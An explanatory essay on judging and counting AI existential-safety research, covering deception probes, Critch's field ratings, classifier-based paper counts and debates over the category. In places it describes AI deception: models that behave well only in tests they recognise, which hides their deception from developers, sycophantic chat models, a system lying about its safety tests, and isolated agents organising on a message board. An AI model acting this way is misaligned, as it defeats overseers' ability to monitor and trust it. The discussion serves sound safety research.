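The 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether probes could detect deception from the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. It is a good candidate for a short sheet because its results are promising but limited. The answers below are an assessment from outside the research team.

| Questions | Answer |
|---|---|
| Overview and direct effects | A capable AI system might deceive its overseers until they could no longer stop it. Probes could reveal the deception earlier. |
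| Diffuse effects | The probes are simple classifiers, so a developer could add them to its other monitoring at little cost. |
| What is at stake | A company is about to let an AI system run its research without supervision. A probe indicates that the system is lying about its safety tests, and the company stops. |
| Fragility | Tick. The researchers trained the probes on artificial examples, and the model was not among the most capable of its time. |
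| Difficulty | No tick. People cannot read a network's internal activity unaided, so a tool could do far better. |
| Dependence on people | Tick. Somebody has to respond correctly when a probe raises an alarm. |
| Competitive pressure | No tick. The probes leave the model as useful as it was. |
| Balance with capabilities | The probes don't make the model more capable, but similar tools might reveal knowledge that a model is hiding, which developers could then exploit. |
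| Other | The lies in the tests may differ from those of a system that has its own reasons to lie. |

The concern about hidden knowledge comes from an overview of research areas that Hendrycks co-wrote, which also lists criticisms of each area. For research on honest AI, the criticisms include that researchers goad models into lying in contrived situations, and that self-aware future models could get around today's methods. The probe study includes more realistic scenarios, which partly addresses the first criticism. It does not address the second, because a success rate on one model is not enough to predict what a more capable model would do.

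A model that can recognise tests creates a further problem. Suppose a developer uses safety training to reduce deception, and the share of tests in which the model deceives falls from 10% to 2%. The training may have removed four fifths of the deception. Or the model may deceive as often as before in real use, but have learned to recognise 80% of the tests and behave well in those. If a model never deceives in a test it recognises,

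rate in tests = rate in real use × (1 − share of tests recognised)

and 10% × (1 − 0.8) is also 2%. The test results alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. The developer would have to estimate how many tests the model recognises, or look for deception in real use.

Probes are less vulnerable than tests of behaviour because they could in principle catch a lie that the model's behaviour doesn't reveal. But researchers can check a probe only against lies they know about, and most of those come from tests. If a model told its most important lies only in real use, the probes' high success rate would not measure how well they catch those lies.

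The problem is worse for questionnaires, since almost any model could recognize one as a test. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares three models' answers to 779 questions on topics such as acquiring power and working without human monitoring. On the 60 questions about sometimes having no human oversight, one model gave 34 risky answers and another gave only 6. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the smaller differences could be, because comparing three pairs of models on 13 topics takes 39 statistical tests, and about two would appear significant at the 5% level even if the models were identical. The results are evidence that models can differ greatly in their answers about oversight, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave if someone actually removed it.

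On this outside assessment, the probe study does not clearly meet the first part of the definition. The researchers rely on other people's arguments that deception could lead to a catastrophe. The Institute accepts work that specifies a dangerous property and provides a way to measure it, but the probes only flag individual answers. Measuring how often a system deceives people in real use would take more work.

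The probes also worked on realistic kinds of deception, so the study meets part two to a limited extent. That is enough for it to count as AI existential safety research. A reviewer should reconsider if the probes turn out to be no better than reading the model's answers, or if they fail on models that can recognise tests.

### Sheets that researchers fill in themselves

Researchers who complete a sheet about their own paper have a stake in the result, especially if money depends on it. The organisers of a 2022 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, offered $50,000 in prizes to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. According to *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, entries had to engage with existing arguments about the risks or about strategies to reduce them. That condition would discourage empty claims, but the prizes still gave researchers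 a reason to look for a connection between their work and existential risk.

There is some evidence that researchers use the sheet, but not of how common the practice is. Hendrycks co-authored both the forecasting paper and *Representation Engineering*, so those two papers mainly show a research group using its own form. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a conceptual paper, also has a sheet. The reason given on the sheet for why the paper helps safety more than capabilities is that it explains how people should consider safety before improving capabilities. This describes the paper's message but gives no evidence that anyone will act on it.

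An outside assessor can correct for some of this bias. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores AI companies' safety policies against weighted criteria, and gives a reason and supporting quotations for each score. xAI got 50% for its coverage of known risks. The assessors credited it for including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and for planning to track how much of its code AI writes, but marked it down for leaving out persuasion and automated AI research without justification. Readers who think 50% is too harsh can check the reasons and quotations behind it. A grant reviewer could do the same with an x-risk sheet by writing a verdict beside each of the applicant's answers and quoting the passage that supports it.

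The form should not be too long. For *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), researchers surveyed experts on the risk that AI could undermine human control by persuading people. They first asked the experts to estimate every variable in their risk model, which the experts found too slow and difficult. They then asked for one overall judgement of each scenario, but the experts found this hard too, and the researchers could not tell which factors had driven the answers. A version between the two caused no complaints. Fifteen questions may be too many for a small grant, but one question about overall relevance would be too few. Grouping the questions, as in the worked example, is a reasonable compromise.

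A funder should also check whether its reviewers agree, and a simple percentage can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers independently judge the same 50 projects. Both accept 35 projects and both reject 5. Each also accepts 5 that the other rejects. They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%, which seems good. But each of them accepts 80% of all projects, so they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% even if they decided at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

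κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The funder could calculate kappa separately for each group of questions. If the reviewers agreed about fragility but not about diffuse effects, the funder would know to rewrite the instructions on diffuse effects.

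The reviewers should record their answers before they discuss them. In a Delphi study, experts give their scores, read one another's comments and may then revise their scores. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, changed scores after reading comments on how many severe harms competition between developers could cause. The change may well have been an improvement, but agreement after a discussion can also mean that a confident colleague has persuaded everyone else. If the funder keeps the answers from before and after the discussion, it can see who changed their mind and whether they gave a reason.

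## Rating research fields and counting the work that qualifies

A funder planning a new programme often has to choose between research fields before it has any projects to assess. In his 2020 essay, Critch compared ten fields, scoring each out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety. He calls the scores "entirely subjective" and says he deferred to essentially nobody else's judgement.

He also scored each field's educational value and its neglect. Educational value is how much someone who cares about existential safety would learn from the field. Neglect is a shortage of technical progress compared with what he thinks is needed, not a lack of publicity.

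| Field | What its researchers work on | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping AI reliable in conditions unlike its training | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | Learning what people want in a form that can guide AI | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI agents that interact | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
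| Agent foundations | The mathematics of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stopping AI from causing damage while it does a task | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines act together | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Making AI decisions fair by some definition | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions, such as voting | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
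| Interpretability | Making AI's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

A field with a low helpfulness score can still be useful, because Critch's scores account for everything people are likely to do with the results, including harm. He gave agent foundations only 3 because he thinks some of its applications could be extremely helpful while others could help someone build a powerful system that threatens humanity. A funder that picked its projects carefully might get much more from the field than the score indicates.

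A field can also score high for reasons that have little to do with its results. Critch gave human-robot interaction a 6 mainly because he wants more AI researchers to spend time thinking about real people. That could be a good reason to fund a training programme, but a project wouldn't meet the Future of Life Institute's definition just because it made its authors think more about people. The scores are opinions about where to put effort, so a reviewer still has to judge each project separately.

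### Problems that companies will solve anyway

Critch gives robustness and preference learning the lowest scores mainly because he thinks companies already have every reason to pay for them. Preference learning helps companies make products that people want. Extra research in these fields would mostly lead companies to release powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties. Critch extends this argument to alignment research in general, and thinks its present value for existential safety is mainly educational.

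In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano, who did early work on preference learning from human feedback, questioned the assumption about release dates. If a company releases a system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability, research on reliability changes only the release date. If the company weighs reliability against other qualities, the research also makes the released system more reliable.

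Suppose a system scores 40 for reliability and 40 for speed, and each score rises by 10 points a year. Research then adds 10 points to reliability at once.

| The company releases the system when | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 50 | In a year, with reliability 50 | Now, with reliability 50 |
| Reliability and speed add up to 100 | In a year, with reliability 50 | In six months, with reliability 55 |

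Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he treats it as the only factor. Both rules assume that companies know how reliable their systems are. In 2026, OpenAI discovered through limited internal use that a model built for long tasks failed in ways its tests had missed. Under either rule, research that makes reliability easier to measure could stop a company from using a system too early.

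Christiano also defended alignment research more directly, arguing that AI systems much more competent than people might pursue things nobody wants. Developers are less likely to build such systems, he said, if they can control what their systems are trying to do. Another commenter, Nisan, doubted that the market would supply enough of this control, because a product could pass a company's internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits without being aligned well enough to prevent a catastrophe.

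Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, agrees with Critch that the commercial incentives are strong, but he put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% if nobody concerned about humanity's long-term future intervenes. That is far from "extremely low", so a funder could accept everything Critch says about incentives and still have good reason to pay for alignment research.

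### One aligned system and a world full of them

Even perfect alignment of one AI system with one person would leave Critch worried about what happens when millions of people and organisations have such systems. He expects events to unfold roughly as follows:

1. Developers learn to build powerful AI that does what its owner wants. They sell it widely, because sales bring in money and hoarding it would cause political trouble.
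2. People, companies and governments all use it to pursue their own aims, and society becomes much harder to understand.
3. Events move too fast for people to monitor, so only algorithms can hold other algorithms to account.
4. Nobody has worked out what rules those algorithms should enforce, and today's laws are not developed enough to manage such an economy.

Critch thinks it would be a terrible idea to let future AI systems write the rules, because people who had not studied the problem could not check the answers. This is why he gave computational social choice a score of 7. He adds that the field is still far from ready for the job.

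This story's view of existing institutions may be its weakest part. Christiano pointed out that firms and governments could use aligned AI too, and that AI systems representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies. If people struggled to understand a more complicated society, their own AI systems could help them, which again requires aligning one system with one person. He agreed that improving institutions is among the most important things anyone could do, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

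Critch answered that "turning up the volume" on everyone's power to act doesn't automatically make society better at surviving. He wants AI systems designed from the start to fit into society, by being transparent and visibly fair to people other than their owners. He thinks this is necessary to get existential risk below 3% or 1%, and he expects the largest share of failures to come from problems other than individual systems having the wrong objectives.

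Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, separated three possible outcomes. In the worst, AI is aligned with nobody. In the next, it is aligned with a small group that takes absolute power. In the best, it is aligned with society as a whole. She listed what a funder would need to know to choose between the two kinds of alignment research:

- how quickly each would progress without extra help;
- how difficult each is;
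- whether progress in one has to wait for progress in the other;
- how bad life under the small group would be for everyone else.

Kosoy was not convinced that alignment with society should be the main focus. One argument for her view is that some social tools depend on alignment with individuals. Nisan gives the example of an AI system that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third. The system has to understand what each person wants before it can find terms that suit them all.

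A reviewer doesn't have to settle this to apply the Institute's definition. The Institute lists work on an AI system's objectives among its examples of part two, and research on how a large number of aligned systems could together cause a catastrophe could count under part one. A funder that wants to cover both possibilities has to divide its money deliberately, because applicants who work on one system and one user may greatly outnumber the rest.

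### Showing that a future rule is feasible

Critch defines a governance demand as social or political pressure for AI to have or avoid some large-scale effect, such as "AI should be fair" or "AI should not cause human extinction." He wants researchers to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start solving the technical problems early. Companies can plausibly call a demand unrealistic when a solution is ten years away, but this is harder when it is only one year away. Once one company has met the demand, its rivals can no longer call it impossible.

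This argument is why interpretability and accountability score highly. Critch compares technology companies with drug companies, which need authorisation to develop synthetic viruses, must follow standard safety procedures and must let outsiders audit them. When he wrote in 2020, almost no similar rules applied to a company that developed a dangerous algorithm in-house. He hoped that researchers who disliked unaccountable AI systems would also come to dislike unaccountable AI companies.

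Koen Holtman, who had worked for a company that makes medical equipment, replied that much of this oversight needs no new research. Regulators already require such companies to document every step of development and testing, and they can keep a product off the market if the records are inadequate. Governments could apply the same rules to powerful AI systems. Holtman therefore ranks interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch does. He ranks corrigibility (getting an AI system to accept correction or shutdown) higher because he sees no low-tech substitute for it.

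Holtman is right about demands that concern a company's conduct, because an inspector can check from documents whether developers ran the tests they promised. But documents can't show whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, and a rule against releasing deceptive models would be hard to enforce without a way to detect deception. An applicant who relies on governance demand should name the demand and explain which missing technique keeps it from being met. One commenter asked Critch for such examples.

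A feasible demand can still be a bad one. Daniel Filan warned that established companies often gain influence over their regulators and end up with rules that are lenient for them and strict for newcomers. He wanted researchers to support only legitimate demands. Critch agreed but still valued imperfect rules such as Europe's data protection law, because they establish that governments will regulate a subject at all, and the details can be improved later.

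Shah used the same argument to defend the two fields that Critch scored lowest. Most demands will be vague requests for AI to have some property, such as honesty about being a machine. To satisfy one, researchers have to decide which behaviour counts, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does in new situations. The training step is close to preference learning, and the last step is out-of-distribution robustness. A funder can therefore accept that governance demand is important and still reject Critch's ranking of the fields.

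### The 2030 forecasts so far

Critch expected five of the ten fields to have neglect scores of 2 or less by 2030. With four years to go, his predictions about which fields people would work in seem more accurate than his predictions about how much progress they would make.

He was right that commerce would drive preference learning, since human feedback has become a standard way to train chatbots. But a neglect score of 0 implies adequate progress, whereas Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. He also expected companies to use interpretability for their own purposes, and OpenAI now monitors its models' internal activity. Yet the deception probes described earlier fell just short of two nines even in tests, which is hard to reconcile with a neglect score close to 2.

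The score for a whole field can mislead funders by hiding a neglected part of it, as in multi-agent research. Critch forecast 0 for the field's neglect, but he didn't expect the field to become more concerned with society. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found no papers specifically about multi-agent safety among the relevant work of three leading AI companies, though there were papers on how agents interact in general, particularly from Google DeepMind. Two years later, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated organised themselves on a message board.

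Critch expected agent foundations to stay the most neglected field, with a rating of 7. It is still rare at the main machine-learning conferences, where interpretability is now common. These observations don't strictly test his predictions, because he didn't specify what would have to happen for a field to move from 6 to 2.

### What different counts include

People who want to know how much existential safety research exists can count papers, researchers or money. Their totals differ widely, partly because they use different rules for what to include. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a machine-learning classifier to count AI safety articles. IAPS sorted a much smaller set of company papers into categories. The Future of Life Institute's fellowships are a small case in which people and money can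 be counted.

| What is counted | Inclusion rule | Total | If only existential safety research counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO's articles, 2019–2024 | Research focused on making AI work as intended with few harmful side effects | About 56,000 | Far fewer, plus some work that ETO leaves out |
| IAPS's papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, January 2022 to July 2024 | Research on developing AI that is unlikely to pose large-scale risks from accidents or misuse | 61 or 80 | Fewer, because a large-scale disaster need not be existential |
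| The Institute's named fellows | People who received its PhD or postdoctoral award | 21 | 21 or fewer, depending on their projects |
| The Institute's 2021 grants programme | Money announced for reducing existential risk | $25 million | Less, if some of it paid for other kinds of work |

ETO lists 11,829 articles with an author at an American organisation and gives this as 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. An earlier edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, put the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000, or roughly 2% of all AI research, and the American share at 30%. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes changes to the data on authors' affiliations, so the drop to 21% doesn't necessarily mean that American researchers have fallen behind.

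ETO's broad definition includes robustness, explainability and bias, so a paper on equalising error rates in court software would count. When the first results came out in 2024, Semafor noted that the researchers had chosen this definition over one limited to existential risks.

Some existential safety research falls outside ETO's total. ETO ordinarily excludes research agendas, which probably rules out ARCHES, one of the clearest examples of part-one research. It also excludes indirect effects, giving the example of an article on how AI might eventually destabilise some types of government, so *Gradual Disempowerment* probably wouldn't count either. Papers on public policy and papers that mainly reframe a problem are also less likely to count. Filtering ETO's 56,000 articles for relevance to existential risk would therefore still miss much of part one.

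ETO's *Documentation* also notes that the count covers only public research with an English title or abstract. This leaves out work that companies keep to themselves and most work in Chinese. ETO says people should treat all its figures as estimates.

### How false positives swamp a rare category

To build its classifier, ETO had staff label articles by hand, then wrote simple rules, often using keywords, to label many more automatically. It kept rules with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74% of the articles a rule picked out were labeled correctly. The classifier learned from these automatic labels. The 74% applies to the rules, not to the finished classifier.

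Someone could try to build a similar classifier for existential safety research, but this research is so rare that the classifier would run into serious trouble. ETO's earlier figures imply about 2.25 million AI articles from 2018 to 2023, since 45,000 is about 2% of that total. Suppose one in 1,000 of these articles is existential safety research, and the classifier recognises 90% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. These figures are invented, and that accuracy would be good for such a vague category.

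| | Articles | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Existential safety research | 2,250 | 2,025 |
| Everything else | 2,247,750 | 22,478 |
| Total | 2,250,000 | 24,503 |

Only about 8% of the flagged articles are existential safety research, and the count is almost 11 times too high. Trends would be wrong as well. If other AI research doubled and existential safety research didn't grow, the number of flagged articles would rise by 92%, and people would probably mistake that for growth in existential safety research.

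In principle, a statistician can correct the total. If N is the number of articles, r is the share of genuine ones that the classifier recognises, and f is the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

genuine articles = (flagged articles − f × N) / (r − f)

With f at 1%, this correction gives the right answer of 2,250. But if the statistician puts f at 0.9%, the answer is about 4,800, and if she puts it at 1.1%, the answer is negative. Hardly anyone could measure f precisely enough to make the correction useful.

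Reading a random sample of the flagged articles is better. If 25 out of 300 are genuine, about 2,000 of the 24,503 are, with a 95% range of roughly 1,300 to 2,900. This estimate is imprecise but no longer wildly wrong. It leaves out the genuine articles that the classifier missed, and finding those would mean reading an enormous number of irrelevant ones.

Another approach is to run the classifier only on articles that ETO already counts as AI safety. Suppose that 1,800 of the 2,250 genuine articles are among those 45,000. The classifier would flag 1,620 of them and 432 others, a total of 2,052. This is close to the true count only because two errors nearly cancel out. It includes the 432 articles that don't belong and leaves out 630 that do, many of them probably research agendas and studies of slow social change.

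*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* gave a language model only the titles of AI companies' publications and had it estimate the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounded each safety probability to yes or no, which can badly distort the total. If ten papers each have a 40% chance of being about safety, the best estimate is that four of them are, but rounding gives a total of zero.

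The comparison between companies was also uneven, because Google DeepMind's list was an index of papers, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were closer to the front page of a company website. Titles also couldn't show whether a paper on ordinary harms belongs to a coherent plan for reducing existential risk, so a classifier could at most find papers that deserve a closer look.

### Sorting by hand

IAPS's inclusion rule is much closer to existential safety than ETO's. It would normally exclude a paper on fairer lending decisions, because the paper doesn't concern large-scale accidents or misuse. A reviewer who wanted only existential safety research would still have to remove papers about disasters humanity could recover from, and might have to add research on gradual loss of human influence, which involves neither an accident nor misuse in the usual sense.

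With so few papers, each decision matters. If the reviewer rejected 15 borderline papers, a total of 61 would fall by about a quarter. But anyone who disagreed could read those 15 papers in a week or two, while nobody could check 56,000 articles that way.

The published totals for the study also differ. IAPS gives 61 papers, while a summary that Stein-Perlman posted gives 80 for the same three companies and the same period. The second total is almost a third higher, so anyone citing a figure should record which version of the count it comes from.

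Hand-sorting works best on a limited set of papers, such as those from one conference, one funder or a few companies. Two reviewers could apply the definition separately to every paper, publish their reasons and report how often they disagreed. They should give a range as well as a total. If both accepted 30 papers and only one accepted another 12, reporting "between 30 and 42" would be more honest than reporting only 36.

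### People and money

Headcounts depend on whether they measure job titles, projects or time. Suppose an organisation employs 100 people in AI safety. Forty spend all their time on research that meets the definition, 20 spend half their time on it, and 40 do something else. The organisation has 100 AI safety staff, 60 people who do some existential safety research, or the equivalent of 50 who do it full-time. All three numbers are correct, but comparisons between organisations should use the same measure for each.

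The number of researchers concerned about existential risk is a poor measure of how many work on it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 interview, Critch guessed that at least 30% of people at a leading AI conference would acknowledge the risk in some way if asked, including some who thought extinction was inevitable. He thought fewer than 10% would say they were going to do something about it. By his estimates, a survey that counted everyone who acknowledged the risk would make the field look several times larger than it is.

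Anyone counting funding has to estimate how much of each grant supports existential safety research. If a funder gives $5 million to a university centre that spends a fifth of its budget on this research, the funder might report $5 million, although only about $1 million supports it. Multi-year grants can also distort yearly totals. The Future of Life Institute announced its $25 million in 2021 as a multi-year programme, so a chart that put the whole amount in 2021 would show a peak followed by an apparent sharp drop.

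Grant totals also omit what AI companies spend on their own researchers, so a field could seem to be losing funding when its members had only moved from universities to companies. The same work can also be counted more than once, for example as a PhD fellow's stipend, as the fellow and as the fellow's papers. Money is the most useful measure for comparing funders, and time for comparing organisations. Papers are easiest for outsiders to check, but a minor result counts as much as a major one unless somebody judges the quality of the papers.

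### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute also publishes an AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade AI companies in several areas, including existential safety. No company got higher than a D in existential safety in either of the Index's 2025 editions.

These grades mainly concern whether a company is prepared to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, not how much existential safety research it does. Its published research is only part of the evidence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all published papers that IAPS counted, but none got above a D. A company could have hundreds of researchers working on deception and still have no convincing plan for what to do if they failed to solve it before the next model was ready. Another company could get a better grade without publishing any research, by promising to stop at a certain level of capability.

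## The case for and against a separate category

Some people think existential safety research is not worth separating from other work on AI harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. A study of biased hiring software and a study of AI systems that might seize power would then belong to the same field, appear at the same conferences and compete for the same funding.

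They contrast this with the Catastrophic Conception, which treats AI safety as wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. They think many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked but follow the Catastrophic Conception in practice.

The Safety Conception is broad, but it doesn't cover every moral question about AI. Work on whether a government may legitimately let an algorithm make its decisions, or on how to do justice to people AI has already harmed, usually falls outside it because its aim isn't to reduce harm.

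The Future of Life Institute could reply that it has never tried to define AI safety, only a narrower category with a different name. Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate this reply and say their arguments apply to any attempt to carve out a discipline that deals only with existential risks from advanced AI, whatever people call it. They argue that a narrower concept doesn't explain what unites the field, and that it leads people to choose worse research and the wrong experts.

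### What unites the field

AI safety includes work as different as philosophical research on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power and technical research on anomaly detection. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, these projects belong together because they aim to prevent harm. The narrower aim of preventing catastrophe doesn't unite them, because most technical research uses existing models, and methods such as interpretability have no deep connection to any particular size of harm. Defining AI safety by catastrophe would therefore exclude much typical work for no good reason. It would also hide the continuity between catastrophes and harms that researchers already study. For example, if AI undermined democracy until people permanently lost political power, that would be a larger version of a familiar harm.

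This is a good argument against using "AI safety" to mean existential safety, but a much weaker one against a separate category with its own name. Cancer researchers use microscopes and statistical methods that work equally well for other diseases, but cancer research isn't an arbitrary category, because its work shares a purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also define AI safety by its purpose, so they can't object to a category just because its purpose is narrower.

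They could object that the line between existential and other harms is less natural than the line between cancer and other diseases. The line is vague, as the choice between a 50% and a 90% loss of the future's value showed, but it can still separate clear cases, such as human extinction and an unfair bail decision.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and claim that no narrower concept could do better than theirs. They examine only one alternative besides the Catastrophic Conception, the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude the philosophical work on power-seeking. Their general claim assumes that any narrower concept loses some continuity between projects. This is true of every category, including the Safety Conception, which separates work on preventing harm from work on justice for its victims.

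### Choosing research and experts

For the other step, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three ways to organise the research community. In the Safe Scenario, people rank projects by how much harm of any kind they can expect to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing it. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harm from future systems counts. In the Engineering Scenario, any harm counts, but only projects that use engineering methods get priority, and governments consult only engineers. They argue that either restriction would make the community prevent less harm, because the community would automatically pass over some good projects and some knowledgeable people. They also object to the Catastrophic Scenario on the grounds that technical work is easier to do and assess on existing systems, and that companies could talk about distant catastrophes while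 resisting effective regulation.

The core of this argument is almost true by definition. If everyone's estimates were right, a community that ranked projects by expected harm prevented would do at least as well as one that ignored some of the harm. The difficulty is in making the estimates. Suppose two projects cost the same. One will prevent 5 deaths from faulty medical software, and the other will lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, the second project saves 8 lives on average and should rank first. But if it lowers the chance by only one in 10 billion, it saves 0.8 lives on average and should rank second, and a committee could not run an experiment to find out which figure is right. If the committee also counted 80 billion future people, the second project would save 8.8 lives on average even at the lower figure, and should rank first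 again.

A ranking "on merit" would thus depend on a guess and a value judgement. A funder that doesn't want to rely entirely on one guess can reserve part of its budget for each kind of harm, but a reserved budget also protects weak projects from comparison with better ones.

Some people worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention in the Safe Scenario. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority, and would still be prioritized if it were the best way to reduce harm. If other work would reduce harm more, the Catastrophic Scenario would be less safe than the Safe Scenario. They suspect that other work would reduce harm more, but they give no estimates to support this.

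Their answer assumes that research on preventing extinction can compete fairly with research on present harms. Present harms have victims who complain and results that researchers can measure before a grant runs out. Extinction provides no such evidence in advance, so a committee that trusted only measured results would tend to undervalue research on preventing it. The lack of evidence can also make that research look better than it is. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a chapter on the funders of such work, warns that they have limited opportunity for useful feedback on which strategies are effective. Funders could keep paying for a useless project for decades without finding out.

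### What peer-reviewed AI safety papers are about

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews published research to examine the field's boundary. It raises the concern that equating AI safety with existential risk could exclude researchers who have other motives, mislead the public about the field, and make people who doubt predictions of existential catastrophe resist safety measures.

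They searched two large research indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, and closed the search on 1 November 2023. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to include a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage of a system's life, such as "train" or "deploy". This produced 2,666 papers, and they found 117 more by looking for work related to 11 influential papers. They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give the need for safe AI as a motive, or were too specific to one application. That left 383 papers, about 14% of the total.

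Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers by the risks they address. The table runs from the most common type to the least.

| Type of risk | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier learns from wrongly labelled data |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a model reaches its decisions |
| System misspecification | The designers misunderstand what the system is required to do |
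| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | An agent breaks a safety limit while it learns by trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | Somebody plants harmful examples in the training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | The world changes after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent tampers with its own reward signal |

The papers that discuss existential risk directly belong to the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older practice of making technology safe, as in aviation, and that it should welcome people with many different motives. They say they don't want to diminish research on existential risk.

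The search probably influenced the order of the table. Statisticians call a method "robust" if bad data has little effect on its results, so a search for that word will find many papers on noise and outliers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they included few preprints and left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss existential risk at length. Existential safety research is therefore likely to be a larger share of all AI safety work than of these 383 papers.

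The review still shows that many AI safety researchers are not working on extinction, so "AI safety" and "AI existential safety" are not interchangeable. This doesn't count against a separate category and may support one, because if "AI safety" includes work on wrongly labelled data, people worried about extinction need another term.

### A community with its own institutions

Another objection concerns the people who do the research. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They argue that it formed from overlapping circles interested in existential risk, in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and in longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. They studied four ways in which the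 community sustains itself:

- web forums and career advice;
- forecasts about AI;
- research papers;
- prize competitions.

In the Overthink interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that the community has its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, and that members post research on forums without peer review and quickly build on one another's work. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors took money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's fund to pay for time off teaching, without asking what ideas lay behind the funding.

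None of this shows that the community is wrong, but it should affect how much weight a reviewer gives to agreement among its members. If ten forecasters read the same books, post on the same forums and depend on the same donors, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached the same view separately. Part one of the Institute's definition depends on which pathways are "most probable", so a reviewer who relies on this community's forecasts should also consult someone outside it.

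In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two groups of researchers are. They used keywords to classify 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% with randomly assigned labels.

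The gap is real, but the 83.1% figure overstates it. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched both sets of keywords. "Safety" in this study also covers much more than existential safety. Roytburg and Miller don't show that separate categories caused the gap, since people may just write papers with colleagues who work nearby.

Separation has some advantages. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* concludes that researchers worried about existential risk shed academia's baggage by building their own ecosystem, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Researchers who don't have to wait for journals can respond to a new model within days, but they may repeat a mistake that an outside referee would have caught.

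### Reasons to keep the category

The best reason for a separate category is that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and engineers fixed what they found. Nick Bostrom argued in his 2002 paper that this kind of trial and error can't work for existential risks. Research on these risks therefore has to rely much more on theory, warning signs and smaller failures, and a record of safe use is much weaker evidence than it would be in most engineering.

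The permanence of an existential catastrophe, however, doesn't justify cutting existential safety off from other safety work. Existential safety researchers can't study the catastrophe itself, so they depend on others who study lesser incidents, and they learned things from the attack on Hugging Face that they hadn't learned from any theory. If Kasirzadeh is right that smaller harms can accumulate into a collapse, they also need to know about those harms for their own sake.

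Another reason is that future generations can't vote, sue or buy a safer product, so no ordinary institution represents them. Many people don't accept that we owe much to merely possible people, but the case doesn't depend entirely on that. A 0.1% chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths among people alive today, which would make it an important problem even on the Safety Conception. The argument relies most on future generations when the probability is far smaller.

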